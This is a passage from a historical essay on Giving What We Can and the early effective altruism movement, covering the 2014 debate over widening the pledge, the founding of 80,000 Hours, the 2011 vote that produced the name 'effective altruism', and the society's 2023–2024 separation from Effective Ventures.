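Singer and MacAskill were both about to publish books on the effective altruism movement. Hutchinson wanted new readers to have one clear thing to do, and thought it could be giving a tenth of their income. She worried that separate pledges for separate causes would divide the movement and make people leave one community for another whenever they changed their minds. Several people told her they hadn't joined because, although they gave or might give to poverty charities, they wouldn't promise to support one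 cause for the rest of their careers.

The change mattered most to donors who wanted to help animals. Hutchinson expected it to make little difference to those concerned about the distant future, because the pledge already covered future people. In practice, the society had already been flexible before the change. One person answering Hutchinson wrote that it had accepted gifts to existential-risk charities since at least 2011, and a reply on the society's behalf confirmed that members could give anywhere if they sincerely interpreted the pledge as allowing it.

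Many existing members disliked the proposal, and Hutchinson reported that members' responses were about evenly split. One argued that the society owed its reputation to a cause that almost every morally serious person supports. He thought other causes had much less common-sense appeal and feared that poverty would end up as "an atavistic facade" for people who privately considered it a distraction. Another had joined because the society was not a club for effective altruists in general. He objected that more speculative causes would benefit from the good reputation of charities fighting malaria. A third pointed out that many of those who promised to join would go on giving as before, so the change might attract signatures without raising more money.

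Hutchinson answered that the society would go on researching and promoting only poverty charities. She did not think admitting other causes weakened the message that fighting poverty was extremely effective. The early effect on membership was small. About fourteen of the people who joined in December and January said they intended to give to causes other than poverty.

### Was poverty a public face?

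In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued that effective altruism as a whole had used global poverty as a facade from the beginning. In her account, the public and new recruits heard about global poverty, while the core members cared about existential risk, the safety of artificial intelligence and other goals of transhumanism, which seeks to use technology to transform human beings. She based this on 4,836 texts, most of them from the movement's own websites and forums.

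Her evidence about Ord's beliefs is good. Ord later wrote that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute, had probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. The two were working together by 2004, and Bostrom helped design the society's first logo. MacAskill also remembers Ord raising existential risk when he first met Ord.

She has much less evidence about the society's purpose when it opened. The only documents dated 2009 in her history of the movement are a publication by Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with introducing him to global health measures, and two blog posts by Rob Wiblin, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. She cites all three to show an interest in existential risk or transhumanism, not as evidence about Giving What We Can.

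The 2009 pledge is hard to explain as a way to recruit support for reducing existential risk. A member who came to care more about human extinction than about poverty would have had to break the promise, stretch its meaning or give extra. Ord also put his own savings into treating worms. Neither Cherwell's interview nor the launch report from Philanthropy Impact mentions existential risk, which is consistent with him hiding an interest in it or simply thinking it was a separate subject. His remarks about farm subsidies suggest a third explanation. He had set lobbying aside because its possible benefit was enormous but the chance that any particular gift would bring it about was unknown, and work against extinction has the same difficulty.

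Members also kept giving mostly to poverty charities. In 2014 the society had 644 members, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, ranked 42nd of the 43 charities listed by amount received from members.

Gleiberman's argument is stronger about people than about money, and about the years after the launch. She quotes MacAskill writing approvingly in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. Two years later, one person replying to Hutchinson called it a "pretty common belief" among people focused on existential risk that poverty made a good introduction to the movement. Another thought it disingenuous not to admit this, while a third replied that familiar examples are simply the clearest way to explain an unfamiliar idea.

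MacAskill's views changed over several years. In the spring of 2009 he thought the idea was insane, but according to Gleiberman, he was listing existential risk among the worthwhile causes on internet forums in 2010. In 2022 he wrote that it had taken him a long time to accept that improving the distant future should be a priority. This looks more like a gradual shift than a plan the founders shared from the start, though the shift began sooner after the launch than his 2022 account suggests.

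## How did the organisation lead to the name "effective altruism"?

The name "effective altruism" came from the need to name a charity. Two years after its launch, Giving What We Can had a sister organisation that advised people on careers. Both wanted to hire staff, and they needed a single charity to employ everyone.

### From charities to careers

Ord's argument about charities also applies to jobs. If one charity does a thousand times as much good per pound as another, working for the first should also do far more good. Ord and MacAskill say in their keynote that they were already discussing careers when they met in 2009.

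In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Benjamin Todd said he was a student at Balliol when he heard Ord speak at one of the college chaplain's Wednesday talks. He signed the pledge about a week later. By 2010 he was choosing between finance and a doctorate in the economics of climate change. At a committee meeting of the society, he mentioned that he might give a talk on which career does the most good. MacAskill had been planning the same talk, so they wrote it together.

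MacAskill and Todd gave the talk in February 2011 to an audience of 20 to 25. MacAskill argued for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Todd then argued that government, research or persuading other people could do even more good, but he says no one remembered his half of the talk. By his count, about six people in the room changed their careers. Afterwards, a future co-founder, probably Richard Batty, told MacAskill that he should start an organisation on the subject. Over the summer Batty, MacAskill, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade set up High Impact Careers. This gap may explain why MacAskill dates the soft launch to February while the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives July as the founding date.

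Todd hated the name. A volunteer called Tom suggested 70,000 Hours, the length of a working life given in the opening line of a paper by MacAskill on earning to give. A friend of Todd's, a professor of poetry, thought 80,000 had a better rhythm, and MacAskill changed the paper to match.

80,000 Hours launched publicly in November 2011, using the press as the society had successfully done. MacAskill went on the BBC's *Today* programme to argue that a banker who donates can do more good than a charity worker, and the team stayed up all night to build a website in time. The organisation now lists its early emphasis on earning to give among its mistakes, because for years people believed that was all it recommended.

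Some people outside the Oxford group had also been looking at how much good a career could do, although Ord recalled in the keynote that nobody else had. Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, recalled asking about "utilitarian careers" on the web forum Felicifia in January 2010, while still at school. Other users suggested three paths: earning to give, working directly on a problem, and building a movement. Todd also credits the blogger Brian Tomasik with writing about earning to give before the Oxford talk. The Oxford group's contribution was to build an organisation around the idea and get it into the news.

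### Choosing the name

The fullest account of the naming is MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014). It quotes the old emails, so it is better evidence than most of what the founders have said about these years. In about August 2011, the two organisations decided to incorporate under one umbrella. MacAskill, then managing director of Giving What We Can, pushed for this so that they could pay staff, starting with Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan. The umbrella organisation's working name was High Impact Alliance.

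The group also wanted a word for people like themselves. Most of the phrases in use, such as "smart giving" and "efficient charity", described only donations, but 80,000 Hours had widened the discussion to how people lived their whole lives. Todd remembers trying out "positive ethics", modelled on positive psychology, for an ethics of doing good instead of avoiding wrong. On 13 October MacAskill emailed the careers team that they needed a name for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". He wrote that the current term was "do-gooder" and that it "sucks".

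In November the directors of both organisations decided to settle the two names by vote. An organiser who signed himself Tom went through the suggestions and noticed that most of them joined an ethical word to a word for doing as much as possible. He therefore drew up three lists for people to combine:

- nine words for the ethical position, including altruist, utilitarian, philanthropist, do-gooder and the invented "benetarian";
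- nine words for the manner, including effective, rational, optimal, professional and hardcore;
- seven words for a group, including centre, alliance, institute and network.

The lists allowed 567 three-part names, and voters could also leave a part out. The group reduced the possibilities to a shortlist of 15.

| Describing word | Names on the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Rational | Rational Altruist Community, Rational Altruist Network, Centre for Rational Altruism, Alliance for Rational Compassion |
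| Optimal | Optimal Altruism Network, Optimal Altruists Forum, Association of Optimal Altruists |
| Evidence-based | Evidence-based Charity Association, Evidence-based Philanthropy Association, Association for Evidence-Based Altruism |
| High impact | High Impact Alliance, High Impact Altruist Network |
| Effective | Effective Utilitarian Community, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| None of these | Big Visions Network |

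Before the vote, nine of the 15 candidate names contained "altruist" or "altruism", but only one of those nine paired it with "effective".

The vote took place on 5 December 2011. MacAskill lists 17 voters, including himself, Ord, Todd, Hutchinson, Morgan and the three men who had started High Impact Careers with him, but he isn't certain that the list is complete. Bernadette Young is not on it. MacAskill had pushed for "effective altruism", while Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism". People from Leverage Research favoured "strategic altruism", which did not reach the shortlist. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won, by quite a clear margin as MacAskill remembers it, and nobody minded the result much.

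He does not give the vote count, and it is unclear which name came second. A comment under his post, apparently his own, lists the Institute for the Development of Effective Altruism as the runner-up, but that name is not on the shortlist he published.

### A legal shell with a public name

MacAskill says that the group intended the Centre for Effective Altruism to have no public presence. It would be a legal entity that held the two organisations and employed their staff. He thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on. Mark Lee and Geoff Anders of Leverage Research disagreed, and they turned out to be right. Ord also remembered doubting that the name would get much use.

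These recollections fit the organisation better than they fit the phrase "effective altruism". The group may well have wanted the charity to be obscure, but it had also been looking for a word that people could use to describe themselves, and the directors intended the same vote to supply one.

The centre hired its first five employees, including Todd, to start in July 2012. The only office space Hutchinson could find that summer was a balcony, about four metres by ten, above the medieval hall of her college, Exeter.

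Outside Oxford, many other names were in circulation. When 80,000 Hours launched, a notice on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, described it as a *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*. In March 2012, 80,000 Hours published a page explaining effective altruism. A week later, in *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman, 2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman listed eight names for what he called a young movement. Kaufman, who wanted to advertise discussions on the subject, included "effective altruism" but leaned towards "smart giving" or "effective giving". GiveWell used "rational altruism" for a while.

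In June 2012 Anthis and Lee announced a network of student groups for the emerging community. According to Anthis, the community had no settled name yet, so at one point they called the network the Strategic Altruism Network, and they eventually chose The High Impact Network, or THINK. MacAskill recalls that its purpose was to promote effective altruism specifically. In November Ruairí Donnelly started a Facebook group called Effective Altruists, which became the main place for online discussion as people left the older forums.

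On 28 February 2013 Kaufman added a note to his post saying that the community seemed to have standardised on "effective altruism". Peter Singer then brought the name to a far larger audience with a talk at the TED conference, Singer (2013), *The why and how of effective altruism*, which has had more than 2.3 million views on TED's website. MacAskill thinks this talk really solidified the term, but he dates its online release to May, more than two months after Kaufman's note. Insiders had therefore settled on the name before most people could watch the talk.

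Giving What We Can promoted the talk and invited viewers to consider taking the pledge. By August, GiveWell had also dropped the old rival term. GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) describes its staff as proud to belong to the "nascent" movement and defines the movement's aim as doing as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour. Including hours extended the definition beyond charity, as MacAskill had wanted when he asked for a new word in October 2011.

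### Earlier uses of the phrase

At least two people had used the phrase years before the vote. In January 2003 someone called Anand wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, an email list about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Anand gave the example of a donor with $1,000 for an AIDS foundation. The gift would be commendable, Anand wrote, but if the donor knew of a use for the money that would do greater and more lasting good, that would be better, even if it was less emotionally satisfying. Singer and Ord would have agreed with the reasoning, but Anand's best-known example of such a use was work towards the singularity, a very different cause from treating intestinal worms.

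Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong, used the term "effective altruist" in a 2007 blog post. He wrote that being one requires thinking with the part of the brain that handles the zeroes in a number, as well as the part that feels sorry for an oil-soaked bird.

When MacAskill published his history, one reader objected that the term "effective altruism" could not have originated in Oxford if Yudkowsky had used it four years earlier. The reader added that Ord and others at the centre read LessWrong, so it was a stretch to call theirs an independent invention. By his own account, Ord was also involved in sponsoring LessWrong and the blog that preceded it through his work at the Future of Humanity Institute.

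Yudkowsky replied that he had been surprised to find the phrase in his own post, and that it would be more surprising if Ord had remembered it than if he had not. The idea has only so many possible names, so people will sometimes choose the same words. He was proud to have used the term once, but thought that saying he had coined it might give him too much credit, especially when the Oxford group had arrived at it again by a more careful process.

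The word lists support him, since "effective" and "altruist" were both ordinary candidates that somebody was likely to combine. Anthis had proposed the similar phrase "effective altruistic studies" on Felicifia as the name of an academic field. The phrase "effective altruism" may still have come from a half-remembered blog post, but it was the 2011 vote that led people to adopt it as a name, not the earlier uses.

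### How much does the launch explain?

The name "effective altruism" can be traced to the 2009 launch of Giving What We Can. One of the society's committee meetings led to the careers talk, the talk led to 80,000 Hours, and the two organisations then needed an umbrella charity to act as their employer. Without Giving What We Can, there would have been no charity to name in December 2011. Someone would probably have named the movement anyway, since Kaufman was asking for suggestions three months later, but the name might have been different, such as "rational altruism" or "smart giving".

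The launch explains much less about where the ideas came from. Singer had published his argument in 1972, health economists had developed the measures that Ord used, and GiveWell had been comparing charities since 2007. In 2016, Ord told an audience that the Oxford story was not the whole story, and he credited GiveWell, the rationalists around LessWrong, and Felicifia.

Accounts of how the community began differ more. Rubenstein describes two founding moments, Giving What We Can in Oxford and GiveWell in the United States. Anthis counts at least four groups that converged between 2008 and 2012: GiveWell and its funders, the Oxford organisations, Felicifia, and LessWrong together with the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* gives Oxford a more central role, treating the other three as precursors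 and dating the start of the years in which the movement "crystallizes" to the launch of Giving What We Can. The Life You Can Save's *Launch of new website and TED talk* instead traces the movement to intellectual leaders such as Singer, who founded that organisation. Anthis also has a stake in the question, since he came to the movement through Felicifia.

Kaufman later wrote that he thought no movement existed at the beginning of 2008 and that one clearly did by 2012. He said a group of people making a pledge together does look like part of a movement, but he did not fully count the launch as the start because the society was specific to global poverty in 2009. His objection is a good one, because effective altruism is supposed to leave the choice of cause open. But it also applies to GiveWell, which funded only global health and development before about 2014, according to the EA Forum.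 It applies less to LessWrong, where a contest in December 2010 invited essays explaining "efficient charity", and least to Felicifia, whose users argued about every cause.

These groups also shared members, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. Four of the 17 people MacAskill remembers voting on the name (himself, Ord, Morgan and Tom Ash) also appear in Anthis's list of Felicifia users. Ord says he was the one who told the LessWrong community about GiveWell. Anthis calls the groups "distinct but overlapping" and hesitates to call anyone a founder of the movement, because dozens of people have worked on it full-time since before 2012. On that view, the launch gave the movement one of its main organisations and, indirectly, its name, but many of its early members gathered elsewhere.

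### Leaving the umbrella

By 2023 the legal entity had grown to include more than ten initiatives and had taken the name Effective Ventures, to distinguish it from one of its projects, which is still called the Centre for Effective Altruism. In December of that year, Giving What We Can announced that it would leave and become independent.

It said that independence would let it fit its governance to its mission, show outsiders more clearly how it worked, control its costs, and manage its own legal and reputational risks, which it did not specify. FTX, whose charitable foundation had funded many of the movement's projects, had collapsed a year earlier, but the announcement drew no connection.

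Giving What We Can presented the separation as its own choice after long consideration, but it would probably have had to leave soon anyway. The accounts of Effective Ventures (2023) record that in November the trustees had decided to turn all the projects they sponsored into independent bodies, and that they expected this to take one to two years. 80,000 Hours also left. On 31 August 2024, Giving What We Can (2024) reported that its separation was complete.

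Giving What We Can left the legal structure but kept using the name "effective altruism". In mid-2026 it still described itself as "participating in the project of effective altruism", with a focus on one resource, money. Its stated mission, however, is only to make effective and significant giving a norm. On its About page, the society calls itself one of the first organisations to embody effective altruism, but notes that the movement now covers a wide variety of projects while the society concentrates on giving.

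Giving What We Can also still depends on the movement for recruits. According to *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026), booths at effective altruism conferences and partnerships with like-minded organisations produced about 30 per cent of the roughly 1,100 new pledges in 2025. The society planned to try booths at other events in 2026. Its members now give to the movement's wider range of causes, but the largest share still goes to causes close to the original focus of the 2009 pledge. In 2025, 48 per cent of pledge donations went to global health and wellbeing, 14 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks and 12 per cent to animal welfare.
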